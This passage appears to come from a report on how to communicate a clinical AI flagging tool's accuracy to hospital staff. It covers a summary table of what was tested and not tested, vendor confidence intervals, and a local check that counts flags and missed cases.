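| What to do | If there is a flag, examine the patient. If there isn't, continue the usual checks. | Inference, from experiments with warnings about AI errors |
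| Who was tested | 1,200 adults at two city teaching hospitals in 2025, of whom 360 (30%) had the condition. | Inference, from readers who misunderstood "out of 1,000" |
| What was not tested | Children, maternity patients, small hospitals, and whether patients do better when staff see the flags. | A trial of short caveats about drugs; the choice of items is inference |
| Check first | Run the tool on 1,000 patients without showing staff the flags. Investigate if there are fewer than 104 or more than 144 flags, or if it misses 7 or more of 30 true cases. | Inference, from statistics |

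Trial evidence from Brick and colleagues also supports the table layout, but nobody has tested the record as a whole on nurses or a purchasing committee.

The vendor would need the hospital's base rate to write this record. Without it, the vendor would probably report the figure from its own study, where 79% of flags were right.

The vendor's sample gives 95% intervals of about 86% to 93% for sensitivity and 88% to 92% for specificity, so the hospital should be ready for 80 to 118 wrong flags per 1,000 patients. A fuller version for the purchasing committee could include these ranges, while the version on the ward should probably stay short.

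Counting the flags takes little work because nobody has to diagnose a patient. If the tool performs as expected, the count will be between 104 and 144 about 95% of the time. A count of 250 would show that something differs from the vendor's test, such as the patients or the way the hospital records its data. A normal count is only mildly reassuring, because the tool could flag the expected number of patients and still pick the wrong ones.

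Counting missed cases takes more work, because staff must find out which unflagged patients had the condition. If sensitivity really is 90%, the tool will miss 7 or more of 30 cases only about 3% of the time. The check will detect a fall in sensitivity to 70% about 84% of the time, but a fall to 80% only about 39% of the time. A hospital with 200 suitable patients a month would need five months to see 1,000, so a small hospital might do better to pool its results with similar hospitals.
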